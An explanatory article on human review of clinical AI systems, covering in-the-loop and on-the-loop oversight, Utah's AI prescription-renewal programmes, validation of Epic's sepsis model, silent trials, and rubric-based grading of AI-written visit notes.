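# Human review and stewardship of AI in clinical care

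## Where a person can check a clinical AI system

Clinical AI is software that uses a patient's data to produce something a health professional would otherwise produce, such as a risk estimate, a reading of a scan, a visit note, or a prescription. Human review means that a qualified person checks the software itself or its results. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their professional work, roughly double the 2023 level, according to *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* in the urgent-care journal JUCM. "Professional work" can include paperwork, so the figure does not show how many doctors use AI in treatment decisions.

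### Four kinds of output

A risk alert is the oldest and simplest kind of clinical AI system. A model reads the patient's record, computes the chance of a future event, and notifies staff when that chance passes a threshold. A typical target is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

An AI image reading is a mark or label on a scan, such as one identifying a lung nodule as probably malignant. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, radiologists most often review and edit this output before it enters the patient's official record.

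Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, produces drafted text. The best-known example is the ambient scribe, which listens during a visit and writes the medical note. It is among the fastest-spreading tools in medicine, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Other systems draft replies to patients' messages or summarise long charts. A faulty risk score is too high or too low, but a faulty draft can leave out the one diagnosis that mattered and still read well. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues' review of the field (*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 2026) stresses this danger.

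The newest kind of output is an action. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as the patient record. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, use a scan to show how agents differ from ordinary models. An ordinary model interprets the image or writes a report, while an agent may also run a second model to outline the lesion, fetch the patient's history, look up the guideline and combine all of it. Agents can do the most to a patient without human help, but researchers have so far tested them least in real care. Fan, Tong and colleagues mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels.

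### Output, decision and action

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example that distinguishes an AI system's output from the resulting decision and action, which people often confuse. An endocrinologist performing a thyroid ultrasound sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The flag is the output, whether to take a biopsy is the endocrinologist's decision, and inserting the needle is the action. Nothing has happened to the patient's body before the needle goes in, but the flag has already changed the doctor's situation. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the patient will be harmed if the tool was right.

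A person can step in between these stages if the system doesn't move automatically from one to the next. After a sepsis alert, there is ample opportunity because a nurse has to walk to the bedside and a doctor has to order the antibiotics. With a drafted message, the only remaining step is to click "send". An agent can leave no opportunity to step in, since the same software approves a renewal and sends it to the pharmacy.

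### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

Three terms describe a person's role in checking a clinical AI system. With a human in the loop, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. In autonomous operation, the AI decides and acts on a case without a person reviewing that case.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work on health information, has published one version of this scheme as a diagram, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*. It shows the three arrangements in order from most to least human oversight and labels the last one "human-out-of-the-loop". The accompanying text, AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, says that "human in the loop" is widely endorsed but poorly defined, and proposes four separate loops. In the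 design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. In the governance loop, an organisation decides which tool to deploy, where, and on what evidence. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output at the point of care. The learning loop covers monitoring and updates after launch. Both documents are effectively drafts, since AMIA's *Policy Summit Pre-Reads* presents the text as a proposal for participants to work on at a 2026 meeting in Washington, with the diagram as its visual companion.

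Writers agree fairly well on the meaning of "in the loop" but less well on "on the loop". In AMIA's diagram, the person on the loop supervises while the AI acts. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* uses the term for someone who monitors performance and steps in when a preset threshold or anomaly appears. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use it to mean review shortly after the action. Someone watching live can stop a prescription, but someone reading the log the next morning can only phone the pharmacy, and the patient may already have collected the drug.

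The same software can run in any of these modes. Poursoltan and colleagues illustrate this with a risk model. A clinician can review its alert before doing anything, the alert can start outreach to the patient that staff check later, or it can trigger a predefined low-risk action with no review of the individual case. In Utah, the makers of two products planned from the start to move them through all three modes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the schedule for one of them, an AI agent from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports on the other, a Nolla Health product that writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

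| Mode | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | First 250 patients: a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy gets it | First 100 patients: a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out |
| On the loop, in the sense of later review | Next 1,000 patients: physicians review every decision afterwards | Next 400 patients: a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly |
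| Autonomous for every case outside the sample | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | A physician checks at least 10% each month |

Press coverage of Utah has sometimes mistaken plans for current practice. Straight Arrow News reported that the state had let AI renew prescriptions "without human oversight". But about three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A later KSL story, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, also reported that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to automate fully soon.

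The table looks like a series of stages to move through, and both companies treat it that way. Poursoltan and colleagues warn against reading the modes that way in general. They argue that keeping a person in the loop may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses.

### One renewal, and five chances to check it

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI agent to handle prescription renewals. A 67-year-old woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks for another 90-day supply. The agent confirms her identity, checks the drug and dose, asks whether the treatment is working and whether she has side effects, reviews her other medicines, allergies and recent blood tests, and proposes the renewal. But it misses that a hospital doctor added spironolactone a month ago. Taken together, the two drugs can raise her potassium to a dangerous level. She forgot to mention the new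 drug, and nobody has tested her blood since it was added.

The agent's questions follow Doctronic's protocol, and both drugs are on the list attached to the Utah agreement. The patient, the clinic and the numbers below are made up.

The earliest check comes before launch. Suppose the clinic runs the agent on 1,000 past requests that its own physicians have already judged, 50 of which nobody should have renewed. The agent stops 40 of those 50. It also stops 95 of the 950 that were perfectly safe. Three standard measures describe the result:

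- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the problem that the tool flags: here 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the problem that the tool leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really have the problem: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

The remaining 865 requests become proposed renewals, and ten of them are wrong. Somebody at the clinic now has to decide whether ten errors are acceptable, and for which drugs. Nobody can tell from the test that the woman on lisinopril will be one of the ten.

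The next chance to check comes before the prescription is sent. A physician opens the patient's file, finds the hospital letter, orders a potassium test and holds the renewal. This step is called sign-off, in which a qualified person approves, changes or rejects one AI output before it takes effect. It is the only check that guarantees a clinician looks at her case before the tablets leave the pharmacy. But if the review screen shows only the agent's summary, the physician will miss whatever the agent left out. A reviewer who sees about 86 good proposals for every bad one also has little reason to stay alert. In experiments with clinicians, researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, makes countering this bias a primary goal of human oversight.

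If the agent sends the renewal itself, without a sign-off, people can still catch the error during operation. Escalation is the AI system's transfer of a case to a person because the case falls outside what the system may decide. Under Doctronic's protocol, for example, the system queries Surescripts, a prescription-data network, and transfers the case to a clinician if the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose. That rule would not help here, since her lisinopril dose never changed. A separate interaction check would help if the agent's data included the new drug. Escalation works only for problems the software detects. The pharmacist is better placed to catch the error, particularly if the same pharmacy filled the spironolactone. In Utah, the pharmacist sees that a renewal came from an AI system and may refer any such renewal to a physician. The patient can also ask for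 a physician, although a patient who feels fine has little reason to.

An audit checks renewals after they have been issued. Suppose the 865 renewals are one month's work and a physician reads a random 5% of them. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten bad ones is about 60%. If the physician reads 10%, it is still about 35%. If the sample includes this woman's case, a phone call may reach her in time, because she has three months of tablets. More often the audit benefits other people, because the auditor notices that the agent keeps missing drugs started in hospital and the clinic fixes that. Poursoltan and colleagues ask of any such arrangement whether staff find errors while they can still be corrected.

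The last check comes after a patient has been harmed. The woman arrives in an emergency department with a disturbed heart rhythm, somebody connects it to the renewal, and the clinic reads the log to find out what information the agent had. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point, and it must report to the state any adverse outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But the emergency department may treat her high potassium without considering who renewed the lisinopril, and Doctronic may never find out. Other harm is gradual, with no single event to prompt an investigation. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter objecting to the Doctronic programme, warned that people who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

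### Two meanings of "validation before implementation"

Almost everyone in this debate wants AI validated before implementation, which can mean either of two checks described above. One is testing the tool before launch by running it on past or live cases and measuring its errors, then deciding whether to use it in patient care at all. The other is sign-off, in which a person checks a single decision before it takes effect. AMIA's governance loop covers approval of the tool, and its clinical loop covers individual decisions.

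Testing an AI agent gives an error rate across many patients, while a physician's sign-off gives an answer about one patient. An organisation can do either without the other. A clinic could test an agent on thousands of records and then let it run unreviewed, or it could buy one it has never tested and have a physician sign every renewal.

This distinction helps explain the Utah dispute. The head of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, speaking only for himself, told KSL that members learned of the programme from news reports of its January launch. In March they asked the state to suspend it. Physicians were signing off every renewal at the time, so there was already validation before implementation in one sense. The board wanted it in the other sense, with people with medical backgrounds reviewing all such proposals "prior to implementation". Nolla took more care to involve the board. HealthDay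 reports that it met the board before it got approval, and that a physician chosen by the board oversees the prescription reviews.

Sign-off and testing are harder to separate in Doctronic's opening phase, where physicians protect the first 250 patients and, by agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, also generate the figures on its performance. This is sensible, but 250 is a small number. If physicians reviewed one renewal for each patient and found none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe renewals could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). That is about the rate in the invented clinic, where ten of 865 were wrong. The agreement's benchmarks also specify what to measure but not what score the AI has to reach.

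Agreement between physician and AI is an unreliable measure of the AI's accuracy. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff both extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies. They also note that a reviewer who changes very little may have an accurate tool or may not be checking carefully.

The checks differ as much in the work they require as in their accuracy. In the invented clinic, a physician signing off on every file would open 865 a month, while a 5–10% audit would cover 43 to 87. Waiting for harm requires no work until someone is hurt. Responsibility is harder to assign. A Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, and under the Doctronic agreement the state will not discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber. Some hospitals appoint an AI steward,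 a person or team who oversees the approval, use, monitoring and withdrawal of these tools. Makers, organisations and clinicians also have legal duties, which vary in extent. Anyone assessing a clinical AI system therefore needs to know which errors each check catches, how much work it requires and who is responsible for it.

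## Testing a tool before it is used on patients

Testing before launch is the only check on a clinical AI system that can keep a bad tool from ever reaching patients. Sign-off, the other kind of validation, begins only at the limited launch, when the tool first affects patients' care.

Testing usually starts with cheap, harmless tests and moves on to expensive, risky ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 paper on choosing drugs for a heart-rhythm disorder, starts with past data, then moves to a hidden run on live cases, small studies with clinicians, and finally a randomised trial. A hospital that buys a finished tool can follow a similar sequence, such as the one below. The stopping results are examples, and a hospital should write down its own numbers before it sees any data, because a team that has spent six months on a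 tool will find reasons to accept 55% when it had hoped for 80%.

| Step | Who judges | Reference standard | What they measure | Result that should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Clinicians who treat these patients | Current care | How common the problem is and how often staff miss it | Nobody can say what a clinician would do differently because of the output |
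| Check the developer's evidence | Clinicians and a statistician | The hospital's own definition of the condition | Accuracy, and how closely the test patients resemble local ones | The developer tested a different question |
| Test on past records | A statistician, with clinicians reading disputed charts | Outcomes in the charts | Accuracy, calibration, subgroups, expected workload | The tool misses more cases than the agreed limit, overall or in one group |
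| Run a silent trial | The same people, plus IT staff | Later outcomes, judged by people who have not seen the outputs | The same, plus missing data, crashes and delays | Accuracy falls well below the earlier result, or outputs arrive too late |
| Test with users | The nurses and doctors who will use it | Prepared cases, some with planted errors | Errors caught, overrides, time taken | Users let serious planted errors through |
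| Start a limited launch | A named clinician in one ward or clinic | The reviewer's own reading of the chart | Errors found at sign-off, workload, harm | The tool seriously harms a patient, or makes more errors than testing predicted |
| Decide whether to expand | The committee that approved the launch | Care without the tool | Patient outcomes and staff time | Patients and staff are no better off |

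Calibration means that predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should develop the condition. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it predicts twice the true risk for everyone.

### What the developer's figure measures

A statement of a tool's intended use has to specify the patients, who will use the tool, when they will use it, and how they are expected to respond to its output. "Predicts sepsis" omits most of this. A hospital needs different tools for finding sepsis before a doctor suspects it and for counting cases for a quality report, and accuracy at one task may be little evidence of accuracy at the other.

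The sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of patient-record software, is the standard example of this problem. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written AUC) is the chance that the tool scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

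In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the university, explained what was wrong with that figure. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, but an alert is meant to find the cases they are missing. Singh disagreed with how Epic defined sepsis and its onset, but did not accuse the company of getting its analysis wrong.

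### Past records: the Epic alert at Michigan

Local validation means testing a tool on an organisation's own patients and workflow before using it in their care. It normally starts with past records, because staff already know how those cases ended and the test puts nobody at risk.

Michigan researchers ran this kind of test on Epic's sepsis model, but only after it had been widely adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

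These figures are easier to judge per 1,000 admissions, of which about 70 involve sepsis:

- Sensitivity was 33%, so the model finds about 23 of the 70 and misses 47.
- Specificity was 83%, so it also flags about 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis.
- Staff therefore get about 181 alerts, of which 23 are right, or roughly one in eight.

Even that overstates the tool's benefit, since doctors had already spotted many of the 23. In the whole study, only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, which is about five per 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 alerts. This number is more useful than the AUROC to a hospital deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert, because it measures the tool against the care patients already get.

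Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each site can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these counts in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after the new version went live. To compare the sites fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

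| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the original, which kept running at the same sites with its scores hidden. At the same 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients the original flagged had sepsis. But the comparison somewhat favours version 2. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and the four-site study used the same definition to decide who had sepsis.

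At Michigan, about one flagged patient in eight has sepsis, the same as in 2021, but the model now catches 60% of cases, up from 33%. This comparison is rough because the definitions and exclusions differ. The workload looks worse if staff want alerts to warn of sepsis that will begin within the next 12 hours, because a hospital then has to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the study.

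The strongest argument for local validation is the variation in the column of thresholds. A hospital with patients like MetroHealth's would get far more alerts than it needed if it copied Michigan's cut-off of 14, and one with patients like Michigan's would miss most of its sepsis cases if it copied Emory's 37. The original model varied even more. Its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so it did worse than chance in at least one test. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

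A tool can be accurate on average but fail for one group of patients, so testers also split the results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Wong and colleagues did this for version 2 and found that accuracy followed each group's sepsis rate, with no large unexplained gaps between groups.

A bad local result may also come from a mistake in setting up the software. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* shows how to rule that out by reproducing the published results first. The researchers tested EAGLE and DeepGEM, two models that use a slide of lung-cancer tissue to predict whether the tumour has an EGFR mutation. On a public dataset, both models matched their published results, with AUROCs of 0.89 for EAGLE and 0.88 for DeepGEM. On 1,759 patients from a cancer centre, EAGLE fell to 0.83 and DeepGEM to 0.68, a gap that a buyer could not have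 predicted from the published figures.

### Grading text

Experts have to build the reference standard for testing a tool that writes visit notes, because two good doctors would write different notes about the same visit. A sepsis score can be checked against whether the patient developed sepsis.

The simplest way to test a tool is to show an expert two texts and ask which is better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared pairs of AI answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The evaluators were blinded, meaning they didn't know which company's system had written which answer, and a custom display showed both answers in the same format. But evaluators could recognize a system by the sources it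 cited, so the researchers treated the comparison with citations as secondary, even though a doctor using the tool would want to see them.

Blinding can also distort the text. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), raters compared blinded versions of 30 AI outputs and 30 physicians' outputs with the originals. Among the AI outputs, they flagged one case of added information and two of changed information that made a clinically significant difference, and they flagged none among the physicians'. Although these cases were few, some graders may have marked the AI on things it hadn't written.

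Preferences also don't show whether the better text is good enough to use. To judge that, graders need a rubric, a list of what the text should contain with a weight for each item. Using the same rubric for every case works badly because the right content depends on the patient. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which emergency-department raters using a common form for grading notes hardly agreed at all.

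Their own method was to write new rubrics for every case. They tested Hyperscribe, an agent built into the patient-record system of the company Canvas Medical. Hyperscribe listens to a visit and turns it into structured entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and lab orders. Twenty clinicians worked on 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic. For each case:

1. A clinician read the transcript and the patient's history.
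2. The clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe and picked the best and the worst.
3. The clinician wrote criteria for a good note and gave each one a weight.
4. A language model used the rubric to score both notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score beat the worst note's highest.

A second clinician did the same independently. The score is a weighted average:

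score = 100 × (sum of weight × satisfaction) ÷ (sum of weights)

Each criterion gets a satisfaction score from 0 to 1. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to recording a new drug, 3 to the follow-up plan and 2 to not repeating old information. A note that fully meets the first and third criteria and half meets the second scores 100 × (5 + 1.5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 85%.

Over seven versions of Hyperscribe, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Nearly all of the gain came in one step, when the team switched to newer underlying language models. Changes to prompts and data formats had barely moved the score. A vendor can make the same kind of switch in an ordinary update, leaving a hospital with a different tool from the one it tested.

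The 95% median also looks better than the full distribution. Even in the best versions, a quarter of the scores were around 80% or lower, and the spread was wide enough that some notes must have scored very badly. A hospital should read those notes before relying on the median. The rubrics measured only whether a note faithfully recorded the visit, so if a doctor prescribed the wrong drug and Hyperscribe recorded it correctly, the note would score well.

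The team measured agreement between graders with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same notes. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.4 means that, ties aside, the rankings put 70% of all pairs of notes in the same order. Rubrics by two clinicians agreed at 0.47 to 0.57 on the first four versions and 0.38 to 0.43 on the last three. Agreement fell because most of the later notes were good, and ranking ten good notes is hard. One reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference."

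Language models can both write the rubrics and apply them, and in this study a model always did the scoring. It usually gave the same note the same score when it graded it again, but this doesn't show that the scores were right, because a model can repeat its mistakes. Requiring each rubric to reproduce its author's choice of best and worst note is a better safeguard, although it eliminated nearly half of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians wrote. This filtering therefore accounts for part of the large gap the team reports between the best and worst notes.

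Machine-written rubrics cost about two cents each, against $29.50 for a clinician's. Their agreement with the clinicians' rubrics rose from 0.34–0.44 on the early versions to 0.42–0.46 on the later ones, which matched or beat the agreement between two clinicians. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to improvement in the machine rubrics. That is hard to reconcile with their method, because they generated only one machine rubric per case, so the notes changed between versions but the rubrics apparently did not. A safer conclusion is that machine rubrics are good for detecting when a new version is worse, provided clinicians keep writing some of the rubrics as a check. The team recommends a similar mix. Canvas Medical funded the work and employs or contracts several of its authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

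### Silent trials

In a silent trial, which some hospitals call a shadow trial, the tool runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the staff who treat the patients. The team freezes the model, connects it to the live data, stores every output, and compares the outputs with the patients' outcomes once those are known. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) treat the lack of this kind of local evidence on accuracy, fairness and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

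A trial in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that sometimes means urine cannot drain, shows why tools need testing before they are used on patients. *The silent trial*, published in 2022, describes a model that predicted which of these infants had an obstruction and was tested on live patients without affecting their treatment. Its AUROC was 0.90 on earlier data but 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients. When the team looked for reasons, they found that the infants' ages had shifted, the balance between left and right obstructed kidneys had changed, and the images now came in a different format. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

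A test on past records can miss such things because somebody has already cleaned and assembled the data. A blood result now in the chart may have arrived six hours after the model would have needed it. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, list practical failures that appear only when a system runs live: the system overlooks an eligible patient, a slide isn't available, a computing job crashes, or a result comes too late to matter. Their software, STEP, runs silent trials of AI that reads tissue slides. It searches the laboratory's records on a schedule, sends each new slide to the model once, retries failures on request and keeps a log that lets staff reconstruct what happened to every case. Three institutions have used it to test EAGLE, one of the two lung-cancer models above. In an earlier silent trial, reported in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation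 model*, EAGLE analyzed slides made after its developers had finished it, so they could not have tuned the model to those slides.

Silent trials also prevent a tool's alerts from influencing the reference standard used to judge it. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A live alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the launch. They would have liked to run both versions silently but could not because the hospitals already relied on the alerts, which is why a silent trial should take place before a hospital depends on the tool.

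A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will use the tool, because nobody responds to it. A sepsis alert that is right every time could still save no one if nurses had learned to dismiss it, while an inaccurate one might do little damage if a doctor checked every flag properly. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing AI models, says that a silent run can detect changes in the data and in calibration, but only a study in which clinicians see the output can measure its effect on decisions and patients. Campanella and colleagues also state that their software does not establish safety or clinical benefit.

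AI agents are harder to test this way than models that only read the chart. An agent that asks the patient about side effects can't run unseen, and its next step depends on the answer. The team can replay old conversations or hold back the final action, but either method tests only part of the agent. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents concentrate on whether the agent got the task right and less consistently examine whether it chose suitable tools or recovered from its errors. A hospital can at least check those steps in the agent's log.

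The team also needs to decide beforehand whether anyone will tell the ward if the hidden tool flags a patient as critically ill and the ward has not noticed. Saying nothing is hard to defend when someone is watching the outputs live, but telling the ward means the trial is no longer silent for that patient. Many teams could avoid the dilemma by looking at the outputs only after discharge, though they should be open about that choice.

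Silent trials are becoming more common, and Campanella and colleagues cite a recent review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. They are not yet standardised. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how organisations oversee AI after development, reports that Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found wide differences in what researchers call a silent trial and how they report it, and no formal guidance on how to run one. When a vendor claims that its tool has passed a silent trial, a buyer should ask how many patients had the condition, who judged the outcomes and whether anyone changed the model during the trial.

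### Users and the first patients

In the next test, the people who will work with the tool try it on prepared cases. The paper on heart-rhythm drugs lists what to look for: whether the tool is usable, how often clinicians override it, what they do when it declines to answer, and whether they follow it when it is wrong. Planting errors in some cases is the obvious way to measure the last of these. For a sepsis alert, the test should also cover what happens after the flag appears. Wong and colleagues suggest a bedside check by a nurse or a short team meeting to sort true alerts from false ones, and a rehearsal would show whether the ward has time for either.

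The next step is a limited launch in one ward or clinic, where a person signs off each output that could affect care. Some faults appear only at this stage. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, collected 107 comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe in real visits over three months. One clinician found that a paused recording could not be stopped without first resuming it. Another found that the agent had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. Rubrics could in principle have caught the second fault but not the first, because they were applied only to finished notes.

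The team's list of categories for sorting complaints includes a more worrying example. The example for an issue that needs longer investigation is one patient's data contaminating another's, with the cause unclear. Even one such case in live use would be a reason to stop, whatever the median score.

Over the three months, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%. The team believes its repairs worked, and the near disappearance of complaints about mixed-up speakers after it rewrote the relevant instructions supports this. But the comments were voluntary and came from keen early users, and nobody counted the errors that clinicians missed or did not report. A hospital that wants an error rate from its limited launch needs someone to check randomly chosen notes against the recordings.

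Before expanding a tool's use, a hospital needs evidence that the tool benefits patients as well as evidence that it is accurate. To test for benefit, the paper on heart-rhythm drugs recommends a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing. Few hospitals could run one alone, but a hospital can introduce a tool ward by ward and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. The four-site sepsis study was not designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, so it does not show whether the alert saves lives. Each new site should also repeat at least the test on past records, given how much the same model's performance varied between four health systems. After that, monitoring the tool is work for an AI steward.

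### Can a small hospital afford this?

Perhaps only university hospitals can do all this testing. The Hyperscribe benchmark took 919 hours of clinicians' time, worth about $92,000 at the team's assumed rate of $100 an hour, plus about $25,000 in computing. A rural hospital may have no statistician, let alone one who can connect a model to live data. If the rule requires full validation before any AI is used, such hospitals will either go without useful tools or ignore the rule. Many larger hospitals already skip this step. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally.

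The objection holds for the full programme, but it is much weaker against a small test designed to detect large failures. A hypothetical hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and a 7% sepsis rate would have about 90 sepsis cases in three months. If the tool found 30 of them, its true sensitivity would probably lie between 24% and 43%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a tool with a claimed sensitivity of 60%. Reading 200 charts at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. An untested tool could also waste staff time. At the error rate of Epic's first version, this hospital would get about 790 false alarms a year, which would take more than 130 hours to handle at ten minutes each.

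A hospital could test a note-writing tool on a similar scale. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study needed about 18 minutes per case, so 50 cases would take about 15 hours.

Small tests cannot show whether a tool works equally well for every group of patients. If only ten of the 90 sepsis patients belong to a minority group and the tool finds six of them, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to find out. They could do this without sharing patient records. The four health systems in the sepsis study each analysed their own data and combined only the results.

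Sharing can also reduce engineering costs. The source code of STEP is public, and the same core program ran at all three institutions. But each institution still had to build its own connection to the laboratory's data, and Campanella and colleagues have not yet measured how much work a new site would need. Developers could also pay for more of the testing. Canvas Medical paid the clinicians who wrote Hyperscribe's rubrics, and re-running the benchmark on a new version cost about $3,600. Before buying a tool, customers can reasonably require the developer to run such tests and show them the results. These tests do not replace the local check, since no developer knows a customer's patients and workflow as well as the customer does.

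Hospitals can also save effort by testing according to risk. The FAIR-AI framework, which Shah and colleagues credit to Wells and colleagues (2025), guides health systems through evaluation before launch and monitoring afterwards, and it sorts tools into risk tiers. A small hospital can apply the same principle by asking how badly an error could hurt someone and whether a person would notice it in time. A tool that drafts appointment reminders might need an afternoon of testing. A note-writing tool needs a sample of graded notes and a limited launch. A sepsis alert needs the local threshold check and a silent trial as well, and an agent that renews prescriptions needs every step in the table. If a hospital cannot do the testing a high-risk tool requires, alone or with partners, it should not switch the tool on. Otherwise the tool's first local test would be on the hospital's patients, which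 justifies the rule even though it may seem hard on small hospitals.

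## Reviewing an AI output before anyone acts on it

Even a well-tested tool makes mistakes, and sign-off gives a qualified person the chance to catch one before it affects a patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should involve.

### What the reviewer does

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a review screen for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's experimental chatbot for interviewing patients. Google built the screen after asking ten outpatient doctors what they would need. It shows the interview transcript on the left, a SOAP note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. A SOAP note is a common medical format with four parts: what the patient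 reported (subjective), what staff observed or measured (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

Part of the reviewer's job is to check that the draft's statements are true. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. In one summary, a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) was listed as "severe", but in the chart it was "moderate". This error is dangerous because severe narrowing can require a new valve, but a reviewer who opens the heart scan report will find it quickly.

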